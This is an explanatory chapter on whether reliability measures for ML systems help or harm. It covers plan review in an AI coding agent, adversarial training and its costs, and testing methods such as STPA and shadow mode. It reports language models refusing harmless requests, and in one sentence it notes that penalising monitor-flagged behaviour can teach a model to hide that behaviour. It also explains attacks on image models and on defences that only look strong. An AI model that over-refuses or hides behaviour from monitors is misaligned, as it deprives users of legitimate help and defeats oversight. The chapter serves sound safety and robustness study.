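Users of Anthropic's agent rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of individual commands. Users see plans less often than commands, and a plan shows what the agent is trying to do, so they have something to judge. Some rejections surely reflect a change of mind or personal taste, so 39% isn't the share of bad plans that users caught, but it does show that they aren't simply clicking "approve" on every plan.

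This suggests asking people fewer questions and giving them more information for answering them. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent normally looks for a safer method when the classifier blocks a command. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. By then something unusual has probably happened, and the user can see what the agent was trying to do.

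Review also works better when people can undo a decision. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the current project without approval, because programmers can inspect the changes later and restore the old version. They don't have to answer within seconds, and their mistakes needn't be final. A deleted production database may be impossible to recover, so a person should review that decision beforehand.

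Waiting for the reviewer should also be harmless, but it isn't when a car stops in an intersection. If the car can pull over before asking for help, a slow answer mostly inconveniences its passenger. Smith has argued that the minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard, because a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't isn't safe enough. In heavy traffic a car may have nowhere to pull over, which is another reason to suspend service early.

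The earlier invoice check's gain of \$12,500 per million invoices depends on the clerk correcting every real error among the flagged readings. With the same costs, the check breaks even if she corrects about 84% of them, and loses money below that. In the example, the clerk types in the amount, which forces her to read the invoice. If the company instead saved time by showing her the model's figure with a "confirm" button, it might lose more from missed errors than it saved in wages. It could test this by adding some invoices with known mistakes to her queue, much as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

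## Training a model to be more robust, and what it can cost

The measures in the previous sections add something around the model, such as a filter, a backup or a clerk. Robustness training instead changes the model itself, so that disturbed inputs are less likely to cause errors. It adds no part to the finished system that could overload or break down. But it also changes how the model handles undisturbed inputs, which are nearly all the inputs in most systems.

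### Training on the worst case

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to make a model get it wrong, often so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* (Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor, 2018) treats it as a fault in the input, much like an empty field or an income in the wrong unit. But attackers look for adversarial examples on purpose, so a model isn't safe just because such inputs hardly ever occur by chance.

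In adversarial training, the model learns from the worst small change to each input instead of from the input itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ the right answer, $\theta$ the model's parameters, and $L$ the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The designer chooses $S$, the set of allowed changes $\delta$. The inner part finds the allowed change that raises the loss most, as an attacker would. The outer part adjusts the parameters to lower the average of these worst losses.

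Suppose model A has an average loss of 0.1 on unaltered images and 3.0 after the worst change, while model B has 0.4 and 0.8. A is better under the ordinary training objective and B is better under the adversarial one, even though B does worse whenever nobody is attacking.

For images, $S$ usually lets each colour value change by at most a fixed amount. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 means each value can rise or fall by at most 8. If training always found the worst change in $S$ and still brought the loss close to zero, no change in $S$ could fool the model on the training inputs. In practice the search is approximate, and even an exact search would not guarantee that the model resists changes outside $S$.

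Mądry and colleagues' best network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was right more than 89% of the time under their strongest attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, the figure was 46%.

### More computing

Each step of the search for a bad change takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so taking seven steps before each update to the model makes training about eight times as long. Mądry and colleagues found that robust networks also have to be considerably larger than networks that only need to classify ordinary images. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that this further increases the computing needed relative to ordinary training. The longer training happens only once, but a larger model needs more computing for every request.

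Developers are still trying to reduce this burden. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, proposes adjusting only some of a network's parameters. This reduces the computation needed for each update, but doesn't by itself remove the search for adversarial examples.

### Lower accuracy on ordinary inputs

Adversarial training, which gives a model extra, difficult examples, can also improve accuracy on ordinary images when training data is scarce. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, especially on MNIST. With the full CIFAR-10 training set, however, accuracy fell, and it fell further as they allowed larger changes to the images. Their undefended network classified 92.2% of ordinary images correctly, but almost none under attack.

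The last column below gives the share of inputs that would have to be under attack for the adversarially trained network to make fewer errors overall. This column is not from the paper.

| Largest allowed change | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Break-even share of attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 3.6% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 8.9% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 23% |

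If robust training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by $A$ percentage points and raises it on attacked inputs by $G$ points, the gain offsets the loss when the share of inputs that are attacked reaches $A/(A+G)$. At the largest limit, $A$ is 12.6 and $G$ is 41.9, so this break-even share is 23%. For a system that nobody attacks, this version is harmful because it raises the error rate from 7.8% to 20.4%. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the break-even share falls to 0.3%.

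Mixing ordinary images into the training recovered part of the lost ordinary accuracy. At the limit of 8/255, it raised ordinary accuracy to 84.7% but lowered accuracy under attack to 37.6%. The drop in ordinary accuracy depends heavily on the task. On MNIST with a small limit, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 29% to 95% without reducing ordinary accuracy.

### Whether the loss is inevitable

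Tsipras and colleagues also constructed a task in which no method could avoid the loss. The model must predict whether a hidden label is $+1$ or $-1$ from one strong clue, which has the right sign 95% of the time, and many weak ones. Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 if the label is $+1$ or $-0.03$ if it is $-1$. One weak clue alone is right about 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 is right more than 99.8% of the time, so an ordinary model relies on the weak clues.

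An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.06 moves the average of the weak clues just as far to the wrong side, and the model is now wrong more than 99.8% of the time. The strong clue is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign. In general, if the strong clue is right with probability $p$ and a model has an ordinary error rate of $e$, its accuracy under this attack is at most

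$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

With $p = 0.95$, a model that is right 99% of the time on ordinary inputs can be right at most 19% of the time under attack. A model that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. More data doesn't remove this trade-off, because it comes from the task itself.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) replies that real image collections don't look like this. In four of them, the distance between images of different classes is much larger than the changes researchers normally allow an attacker to make. If we draw a ball around each image, just large enough to contain every allowed change, balls from different classes don't overlap. A classifier that gives the correct answer throughout each ball is both accurate and robust. The paper proves that such a classifier exists for data separated in this way, and gives small demonstrations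 with neural networks on some of the collections.

Both results can be true because the classes overlap after the attacker has acted in the first result's task, but not in the second's data. The reply undermines any claim that the loss on CIFAR-10 follows from the nature of the data. But it proves only that a robust and accurate classifier exists, and doesn't provide a training method that finds one. Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that models might still get their accuracy from fragile clues even where such a classifier exists.

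Newer methods have reduced the loss of accuracy on ordinary images, as we would expect if the fault lies in the methods. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers with undefended ones. The robust classifiers trained for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, averaged 62.6% accuracy on ordinary images in 2019 and 77.4% in 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary images and 75.3% under attack. Both figures are much higher than those in the table above for the same limit of 8/255.

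The loss hasn't disappeared, however. Bunzel compared robust models with undefended models of exactly the same design where he could find published accuracies for the undefended ones, which he didn't train himself. The robust models were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the images and the limit. Only two of the 186 were more accurate than their undefended counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. The newest robust model dates from 2024, so a designer may be able to do somewhat better now, but in October 2026 *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* still called the trade-off "hard to handle".

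Comparing models of the same design isolates the effect of the training, but a designer can choose a different design if she goes without the defence. In Bunzel's comparison, the best undefended CIFAR-10 model was right 99.5% of the time when not under attack, 5.9 percentage points more than the most robust model. If attacks always fool the undefended model, the robust model makes fewer errors overall once about 7% of inputs are under attack.

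### Ignoring changes that matter

A model trained to ignore small changes in its input may also ignore one that changes the right answer. For example, it might read \$12.50 on an invoice as \$1,250, because the two amounts differ by little more than a decimal point.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this on MNIST, the only image collection for which they thought strongly robust models existed. They altered digits within the usual limits to change how people read them. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. They then asked 40 people to label the altered digits, kept those that people read as a different number, and checked whether various models' predictions had changed too.

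Every robust model did worse on these digits than an undefended one. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, the undefended network's labels matched people's on 33% of the digits. A network trained to withstand changes of up to that size matched none. The sample was small, because at that limit people had read only about a fifth of 100 automatically altered digits, and a quarter of those altered by hand, as a different digit. But the researchers also trained a series of networks to withstand increasingly large changes, and the more robust ones detected fewer of the alterations.

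Their most troubling result concerns a model whose developers had proved that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its answer. The model agreed with people on 63% of 100 digits that a program had altered within that limit, and on 12% of 50 that a researcher had altered by hand. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed only that the model's answer would stay the same, even when the alteration meant that it should change.

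The cause is the choice of $S$. A limit on pixel changes is a crude measure of whether two images look the same to a person, and it can be badly wrong. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered versions of a goldfinch photograph, one with a pineapple in place of the bird and one with faint random noise. Both differ from the original by the same amount on a common measure of total pixel change. A model that ignores every change of that size will therefore give the pineapple the same label as the goldfinch. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that defining a distance that always agrees with human judgement is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

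Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but networks trained with large limits still did worse than the undefended one. The researchers expected the same effect in other image tasks once models became robust enough. We can't tell from Bunzel's figures whether that has happened, because accuracy under attack counts an unchanged answer as a success. According to work that Tramèr and colleagues cite, changes of 25/255 to photographs like those in CIFAR-10 can reliably fool people, and the limit in Bunzel's CIFAR-10 comparison is well below that, at 8/255. This is somewhat reassuring for photographs, but not for an invoice reader, which has to notice a change as small as a dot.

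### Leaking training data

Adversarial training can also make membership inference easier, which means finding out whether a particular person's data was used to train a model. If a hospital trains a model on its patients' records, anyone who can tell that a person's record was in the training set learns that the person was a patient there.

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, measured how often an outsider could correctly guess whether an image had been in the training set. Half of the images tested had been, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The outsider was right 57.4% of the time for an undefended CIFAR-10 network and 75.7% of the time for one trained with Mądry and colleagues' form of adversarial training, an advantage over random guessing 3.5 times as large. Across three image collections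 and six defences, the defences increased this advantage by a factor of up to 4.5.

This happened because the network had become robust mainly around its training images. Under attack, it classified 96% of those correctly but only 47% of new ones, and a difference that large makes the training images easier to identify. Networks trained against smaller changes revealed less about their training images. With changes limited to 2/255, the outsider was right 66.5% of the time, still clearly more often than with the undefended network.

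These figures somewhat favor the outsider, because the researchers chose the decision threshold that worked best. Testing on equal numbers of patients and other people also makes the attack look more useful than it would be where patients are rare. Suppose that only 100 of 10,000 people were patients and that the outsider classifies 75.7% of each group correctly. He will correctly name about 76 patients and wrongly name about 2,400 other people, so a person he names has only a 3% chance of having been a patient. However, averages can hide the people most at risk. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, describe a score that identifies individuals whose membership an attacker can infer with high confidence.

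The networks are from 2019, so the leak in a current model may be much larger or smaller. A developer can get an early warning of a leak by comparing the model's accuracy under attack on training data and on new data. The leak hardly matters for a model trained only on public photographs of lorries and frogs.

### Defences that only look strong

The defences described above have drawbacks, but they do make models more robust. Others add very little robustness and only make the test harder to run. The false assurance they give can be worse than having no defence if it leads a company to drop a measure that was working.

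A tester usually searches for harmful changes to an input using the model's gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would affect the loss. A defence can make the gradient missing, random or misleading. The tester's program then fails to find harmful changes, although they still exist and another method may find them. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls the resulting accuracy superficial.

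In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences against altered images from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. None had a mathematical guarantee, but their designers claimed they would withstand an attacker who knew everything about the model. Seven of the nine relied on obscuring the gradient, and the researchers found that an attacker could get round such defences. Song and Mittal found that existing defences against membership inference were also less effective than their designers had reported.

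The arithmetic of such tests explains why this happens so easily. A model's true accuracy under attack is the share of inputs for which no allowed change produces an error. A test tries only some of the changes, so it can find too few errors but never too many. If a weak test fools a model on 200 of 1,000 images, the reported accuracy is 80%. If a stronger one fools it on 700, the true figure is at most 30%, and it was at most 30% all along. A proof works in the other direction and gives a figure that the true one can't fall below, though *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that such guarantees are often conservative. (And as the altered digits showed, a proof about the wrong set of changes can also mislead.)

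Some warning signs can show that a defence is weaker than it looks. One is that attackers who can't see inside the model succeed where attackers with full access fail. This is suspicious because extra knowledge should never make an attack harder. Researchers began to use a list of five such signs as a test, and treated a defence as sound if it showed none of them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list doesn't cover every case, so a weak defence can still pass.

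Adversarial training has fared better than most other defences. Tsipras and colleagues argue that its robustness is less likely to come from an obscured gradient, because following an adversarially trained model's gradient gradually turns a picture into a recognisable member of another class. Bunzel's figures come from a standard combination of four attacks, a more demanding test than many early defences faced, but they are still upper limits on robustness.

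### Safety training of language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, as well as placing filter models around them. The side effect that users notice most is the refusal of harmless requests. A model trained to refuse questions about killing people may also refuse to help a programmer kill a frozen process. Like the digit classifiers that read an altered 3 as a 3, it gives the same response to many similar inputs, some of which need a different one.

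Two public test sets, XSTest and OR-Bench, measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They also include requests that a model should refuse, since otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. Most users will see a lower refusal rate on harmless requests than these sets report, because the sets consist of difficult cases. Suppose a model refuses 20% of harmless requests that look dangerous and 0.1% of all other harmless requests. If one harmless request in 100 looks dangerous, the model refuses about 0.3% of harmless requests overall. As with filters, specialists such as chemists will see a much higher rate.

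Safety training may also affect how well a model reasons, because it adjusts parameters that the model uses for other work. But a lower test score after safety training doesn't prove that reasoning got worse, because the model may have refused questions it could answer. For example, a model's score on a science test might fall from 80% to 74%. If it refused 5% of the questions, all of which it used to get right, worse reasoning can explain only one of the six points lost. Developers can remedy the refusals by including more harmless questions that sound alarming in training, but poorer reasoning needs a different remedy.

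A developer can only find out whether robustness training has damaged a model's other abilities by testing the same model before and after training, on tasks unrelated to safety. Any safety filters also have to be off during both tests. Claude Fable 5's performance on science questions dropped when its safeguards intervened, so that drop isn't evidence that training had damaged its reasoning. Some loss isn't inevitable, since adversarial training did not reduce performance on MNIST when the limit on perturbations was small.

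Penalising a model for behaviour that a monitor flags can also teach it to hide that behaviour rather than stop, so fewer alarms after training don't prove that the model has improved.

### Telling a worthwhile trade from a bad one

The decision first requires stating what an attacker can change, how many attempts they get and how much each success costs. Suppose the company that pays a million invoices, with an error rate of 1% and a cost of \$10 per error, is also sent 30 subtly altered invoices by fraudsters. The current model misreads all 30, and each misreading costs \$5,000. Adversarial training would stop half of these frauds but raise the ordinary error rate to 1.5%. The company would save \$75,000 in fraud and lose \$50,000 through 5,000 extra errors, a gain of \$25,000 before the cost of training.

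Suppose each fraudster can send three versions of an invoice, and each version has an independent 50% chance of working. At least one then gets through 87.5% of the time. The saving shrinks to \$18,750, leaving the company \$31,250 worse off than without the training. Accuracy under attack normally measures a single attempt, so it is a poor guide to how often an attacker who can keep trying will succeed. A limit on resubmissions, or the earlier rule for unusually large bills, might be worth more to this company than the training.

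The next step is to compare the more robust model with the best undefended model the company could have, both on ordinary inputs and on inputs that have shifted in ways the training didn't anticipate. The comparison should include changes that the model must not ignore, such as a moved decimal point. Robustness to one kind of disturbance may not carry over to others, or even to a slightly stronger version of the same kind. Tramèr and colleagues report that a model trained to withstand changes of 0.3 per pixel has very little resistance to changes of 0.4.

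Galloway and colleagues therefore recommend testing a model against many kinds of fault, including random noise, rotation and deformation, and increasing the severity of each step by step. A good model gets worse gradually. In their experiment on photographs of house numbers, the decline was more gradual with weight decay, a common training setting that keeps a model's parameters small, but ordinary accuracy fell from 94% to 90%. They tested one small network on 1,000 images, so the figures may not hold elsewhere. Still, weight decay requires almost no extra computation, so a designer can try it before adversarial training, which requires more.

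Finally, someone who knows how the defence works has to try to break it with attacks adapted to it. The people who built it are poorly suited to this, because they tend to test for the weaknesses they had in mind when designing it. Mądry and colleagues published their code and invited other researchers to attack their networks. A company with a confidential model can get much the same benefit by hiring outsiders, as long as it gives them full access and enough time to invent an attack the designers haven't prepared for.

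## Testing whether a measure helps or harms

Outsiders who try to break a robust model can show how well it withstands attack. Designers also need other tests to find out whether a filter, fallback or emergency action does more good than harm. It makes sense to start with tests that can't hurt anybody: a designer can analyse the measure on paper, then have it record what it would have done without acting on it. Only later would the designer let the measure affect real cases.

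### How the measure itself can fail

A reliability measure can itself fail, but teams usually analyse only how the model can fail before adding one. When NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft that ran two versions of its control software, every software problem came from the code that managed the redundancy, which engineers had added to protect against software errors. The control software itself was much simpler and worked perfectly.

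Analysts can look for such problems before building anything by using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that older methods try to predict accidents caused by isolated component failures, whereas STPA also covers unsafe interactions between components that work correctly. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) describe how the analyst lists the losses to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them, diagrams who or what controls each process, looks for control actions that could be unsafe, and works out why each might happen. A fault-handling measure counts as a controller, and one of their examples of an unsafe action is an output check that suppresses correct answers.

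According to the *STPA Handbook*, a control action can be unsafe in four ways:

- The controller doesn't take the action when it is needed.
- The controller takes the action when doing so is dangerous.
- The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The action stops too soon or goes on too long.

The analyst also has to state the context. In the handbook's main example, an aircraft's automatic brakes have to work after landing, but braking during a normal take-off is dangerous.

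A safeguard against braking at the wrong time can also keep an aircraft from braking when it needs to, as happened in an accident at Warsaw in September 1993 that Thomas (2018) uses as a teaching case. The software on a Lufthansa Airbus A320 determined whether the aircraft was on the ground by checking for 6.3 tons of weight on each main landing gear strut and for wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The aircraft landed in a crosswind, so one side touched down first, and its wheels slid over the wet runway instead of turning. The software delayed the wheel brakes by four seconds and reverse thrust by nine, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died. The software had worked as designed, and Airbus later reduced the weight threshold from 6.3 tons to 2.

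The same method works for the check on scanned invoices. The check's control action is to hold an invoice and send it to the clerk, and the losses to avoid are wrong or late payments.

| What goes wrong | Example | Possible cause | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to act | A misread amount goes through and the company overpays | Developers built the check from printed invoices, and this one is handwritten | Test handwritten invoices separately |
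| Acts when it should not | A correct invoice waits, and the supplier gets its money late | The supplier has redesigned its invoices | Alert someone when one supplier causes many alarms |
| Acts too late | The hold arrives after the payment has gone out | The check runs in the background and payments go out hourly | Make payment wait for the check's result |
| Acts for too long | An invoice stays on hold for weeks | The clerk is on leave and nobody else sees the queue | Set a time limit, after which a manager gets the case |
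| Acts on wrong information | The check flags every bill from one supplier | It compares euros with a usual bill in dollars | Store the currency with the amount |
| Conflicts with another measure | The supplier gets two payments | The payment software treats a held invoice as timed out and sends it again | Give each invoice one payment number and refuse repeats |

Strictly speaking, STPA treats wrong information and conflicts as causes of unsafe actions. Slides on the website of IPA, Japan's agency for promoting information technology, list both, along with missing feedback and delays. Wrong information and conflicts have their own rows here because teams that design one measure at a time easily overlook them. The handbook warns that when two controllers act on the same process without communicating, each may make wrong assumptions about the other or leave a problem for the other to solve.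 For example, the accounts department may stop looking for odd amounts because it believes the check has already done so.

Hong and colleagues tried the method on an app that recommends hiking trails, using a language model to produce most of the lists. For under \$2, the model suggested 1,159 hazards, which the researchers merged into 50. One remedy was a dashboard for monitoring the system. Before anyone had built the dashboard, the researchers analysed it as a controller in its own right and found nothing in the design to ensure that people would check it regularly or keep checking it after too many notifications. Their position paper has only one example, so it doesn't show how many real failures such an analysis would prevent.

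### What the analysis misses

The main alternative is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The analyst asks how each component could fail and what would follow, then scores each failure by risk.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. Together they found 30 different hazards, so each method missed at least eight. The paper's text gives nine hazards that only STPA found, but its table shows 11, because two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two hazards in the FMEA list. In three of the 11, the car braked unnecessarily, which is the kind of failure that matters most when judging a protective measure.

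That result favours STPA less than it seems to. One person did each analysis, so the difference in results may be due to the two people rather than the methods. FMEA also found eight hazards that STPA missed, and it ranks hazards by risk, which STPA has no step for. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to learned control policies, describes STPA as a worst-case method. A designer who uses STPA alone can therefore end up with a long list of hazards and no idea which are likely. But FMEA considers one cause at a time, so it is poorly suited to finding a double payment caused by a hold and a retry together.

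Neither method found any human errors in the braking system, perhaps because people had so little to do in it. Both methods also depend on the analyst's assumptions. The STPA analysis rated a missing collision warning as negligible because the automatic brakes would still prevent a crash if everything else worked. But the warning and the brakes relied on the same estimate of whether a collision was likely, so one wrong estimate could stop both from working.

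### Shadow mode

An analysis on paper can show what might go wrong, but not how often. Running the measure in shadow mode can provide some of those frequencies. In this mode, the measure runs on live traffic and records what it would have done, but it cannot delay requests or change any data.

Suppose a company tries a new invoice check in shadow mode for a day. It flags 300 of 10,000 invoices, and people who examine all 300 find that the model misread 45 of them. With the same costs as in the earlier invoice example (\$10 per uncaught error, \$1 per flagged invoice for the clerk and \$0.01 per invoice for the check), and assuming that the clerk corrects every real error, the net gain in dollars would have been

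$$45(10) - 300(1) - 10{,}000(0.01) = 50$$

With 300 alarms, the check breaks even at 40 real errors. It found 45, but on another day with the same underlying error rate it could easily have found 35. The 95% range around 45 is roughly 33 to 57, so the result could be anything from a loss of \$70 to a gain of \$170, and the company doesn't know whether the check makes money. If the true gain is \$50 a day, the company would have to run the test on about 120,000 invoices, or 12 days' worth, to have an 80% chance of ruling out luck.

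The alarms also don't show how many errors the check missed. To estimate that number, the company picks 500 of the 9,700 unflagged invoices at random and examines them by hand. Five (1%) are wrong, which suggests that the check missed about 97 errors. Adding the 45 errors it caught gives a total of about 142 for the day, so the check caught about 32% of the model's errors.

| | Estimate | Approximate 95% range |
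|---|---|---|
| Real errors among the 300 alarms | 45 | 33 to 57 |
| Net gain for the day | \$50 | −\$70 to \$170 |
| Errors missed | 97 | 32 to 225 |
| Detection rate | 32% | 17% to 58% |

(The last range treats the 45 as exact, so the real uncertainty is slightly larger.)

The share of alarms that are real shows whether an average alarm is worth the clerk's time. Each alarm takes \$1 of work and each caught error saves \$10, so the alarms are worth checking if more than 10% are real, and here 15% are. The net gain shows whether the check also covers its running cost, and the detection rate shows how much of the problem remains. The company would lose \$1,420 a day without the check and \$1,370 with it, so looking for a better check would probably be more useful than spending 12 days proving that this one gains \$50 a day.

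If the check gives each invoice a score, the company can use the recorded alarms in that search to see what would have happened with a stricter threshold. Suppose the 100 weakest alarms include only four real errors. Dropping those alarms leaves 200 alarms and 41 errors, and the gain rises to \$110. The company should confirm this on another day's invoices, because a threshold usually performs better on the data used to choose it than on new data.

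For some systems, such as a bank's check on loan applicants, shadow mode is the last chance to collect this information, because the bank can't observe whether the people it turns away would have repaid.

But since the measure takes no action in shadow mode, the test can't show what its actions would lead to. It doesn't show whether the clerk would correct the flagged invoices or approve them as they are. A car in shadow mode can record that it would have braked, but not whether the driver behind would have stopped in time.

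### Fault injection

A day of ordinary traffic may not include a currency mix-up or a crashed server, so the designer has to create them. *Safety* suggests borrowing from chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately breaking parts of a live system. It recommends feeding wrong model predictions into the live product so that developers have to make the product safe despite them. Whether this is sensible depends on the product. A video site can show a few odd recommendations, but a company should inject misread invoices into a test copy of its payment system before it risks real money.

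The faults should include the failures of the measure listed in the hazard table. The team can stop the check, delay its answers by an hour, leave the clerk's queue unattended, or resend an invoice that is on hold. Stopping the check forces the team to decide whether invoices should then go through unchecked or wait, which teams often leave to chance. Letting the invoices through and alerting somebody is probably better here, since a day without the check costs about \$50.

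The opposite fault is much more expensive. If the check gets stuck and flags everything, the clerks must type in all 10,000 invoices. Even if there are enough clerks and they correct all 142 errors, the company ends up about \$8,700 worse off than with no check, which cancels the gain from 174 normal days. A rule that switches the check off and calls an engineer after 600 alarms in a day would limit the loss to about \$600. The team should inject this fault too, to make sure the rule works.

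Fault injection shows how the system behaves when a fault occurs, but not how often the fault will occur. It also tends to make a measure look better than it is when the same people choose both the faults and the measure, as Paul and Nandy did.

### A limited release with a comparison group

Next, the company applies the measure to a small, randomly chosen share of real cases and handles the rest as before. Random choice matters because if the company starts with its most cooperative suppliers, it can't tell whether a difference comes from the check or from the suppliers. The company then compares the total loss in each group, including late payments and complaints, rather than the number of errors recorded as caught by the check.

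Such a comparison can reveal surprises but is poor at measuring small gains. In shadow mode, the company can work out what would happen to each invoice with and without the check. In a release, it compares different invoices, so chance differences between the groups add a lot of noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of \$50 per 10,000 invoices, it would need about 750,000 invoices in each group. With only 10,000 in each, it could reliably detect a difference of about \$430, which is enough to reveal a clerk who approves everything or a payment system that pays twice.

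A small release can also miss problems that appear only at full load. At 5% of traffic, the check sends the clerk 15 invoices a day instead of 300, and she may handle 15 well even if she couldn't handle 300. If the two groups share a server, retries in one can slow down both, and the comparison will then show no difference in speed. The company needs a separate test at full load before it extends the release to everyone.

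The early stages of testing a machine that can hurt people have to take place away from the public. *Safety* describes the usual order for automated vehicles, which is simulation, then closed tracks, then public roads with a driver ready to take over. Before any release, the team should decide what result will make it stop. If it checks the figures every morning and stops as soon as they are favourable, it will eventually mistake chance variation for a benefit.

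After the full release, the company continues monitoring, mostly by repeating the shadow test on a small scale. Every month it needs to examine a random sample of flagged invoices and another of unflagged ones, and count how often the check fires, how long cases wait and how often the clerk overrules the check. It should also redo the whole calculation whenever it replaces the model.

### What a clean record can show

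Suppose a company's delivery robots have made 3,000 emergency stops, and reviewers have found that none of them did any harm. This doesn't mean that the rate of harmful stops is zero. If each stop has a probability $p$ of doing harm, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent stops is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

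$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 stops, it gives an upper limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence. If the fleet makes 300 stops a day, the record is compatible with one harmful stop every three or four days. One harmful stop among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

The value of $n$ should be the number of times the measure acted. A team that divides by all the robots' trips, most of which involve no emergency stop, will get a much smaller figure that is of little use for judging whether stopping is safe. Someone must also have checked the outcome of each stop, because the calculation treats unrecorded harm as no harm.

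The rule helps little with rare catastrophes. To show that fewer than one stop in a million does harm, the company would need three million harmless stops, which would take this fleet 27 years. The calculation also assumes that future stops will resemble those in the test. If one stop in 100,000 happens on a railway crossing, a test of 3,000 stops has a 97% chance of including none on a crossing. Similarly, Cruise could have recorded thousands of harmless pullovers without learning anything about pulling over when a person was under the car.

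*Safety* notes that developers usually combine evidence from the field with evidence of a careful engineering process, because field trials must be very long to cover rare cases. For the robots, that means identifying the railway crossing in the hazard analysis and deliberately testing how they behave on one, in simulation or on a closed track. A few hundred tests can show what the robot does on a crossing, but not how often it will reach one. The company could also change the design so that a robot finishes crossing before it stops.

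### What safety standards ask

A measure that acts wrongly counts as a hazard in the standards for road vehicles, though they deal with it in different places.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it. The ratings run from A to D, with D demanding the most care, and hazards below A need only ordinary quality management. Failures of equipment meant to protect people can rate highly. An airbag that goes off when it shouldn't gets a D, and some kinds of unintended braking get a C.

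ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a sensor can't detect an obstacle in certain light. The Cruise pullover is an example, because consultants found no hardware or software failure. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm describe a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the driver may let go when they still need to steer. The researchers concluded that ISO 26262 required only quality management, because the driver remains responsible, but when they applied ISO 21448, they still found a hazard that needed further assessment.

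ISO 21448 refers to several principles for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. As Abbaspour and colleagues summarise them, the automated function should be no riskier than a competent human driver or the system already in use, and its safety benefit should outweigh any new risks. This is close to asking whether a measure is harmful in the sense used here.

ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for artificial intelligence in road vehicles. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that developers use it with the other two standards, and that it adds a step in which they assign safety requirements to the AI system. But *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component, such as error rates, and says this hasn't happened for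 cars that drive themselves under some conditions and otherwise hand over to a person. A designer therefore still has to work out how many false alarms are acceptable.

A measure can also seem more compliant than it is. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues that its monitor, FAME, meets ISO 26262's requirements for a safety mechanism because it detects silent failures of an AI component and triggers a safe state. This is the developers' own reading of the standard, and for false alarms the argument holds only if entering the safe state unnecessarily is also safe.

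IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems from which ISO 26262 derives, has a similar weakness. It sets its integrity levels by how rarely a protective function fails dangerously. It classifies a fault as a "safe failure" if the fault makes the function operate needlessly and so puts the equipment into a safe state. The term suits a machine tool that can stop at any moment without hurting anyone, but it would be misleading for a car in fast traffic, where the designer has to list needless stopping as a separate hazard.

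### When to change or remove a measure

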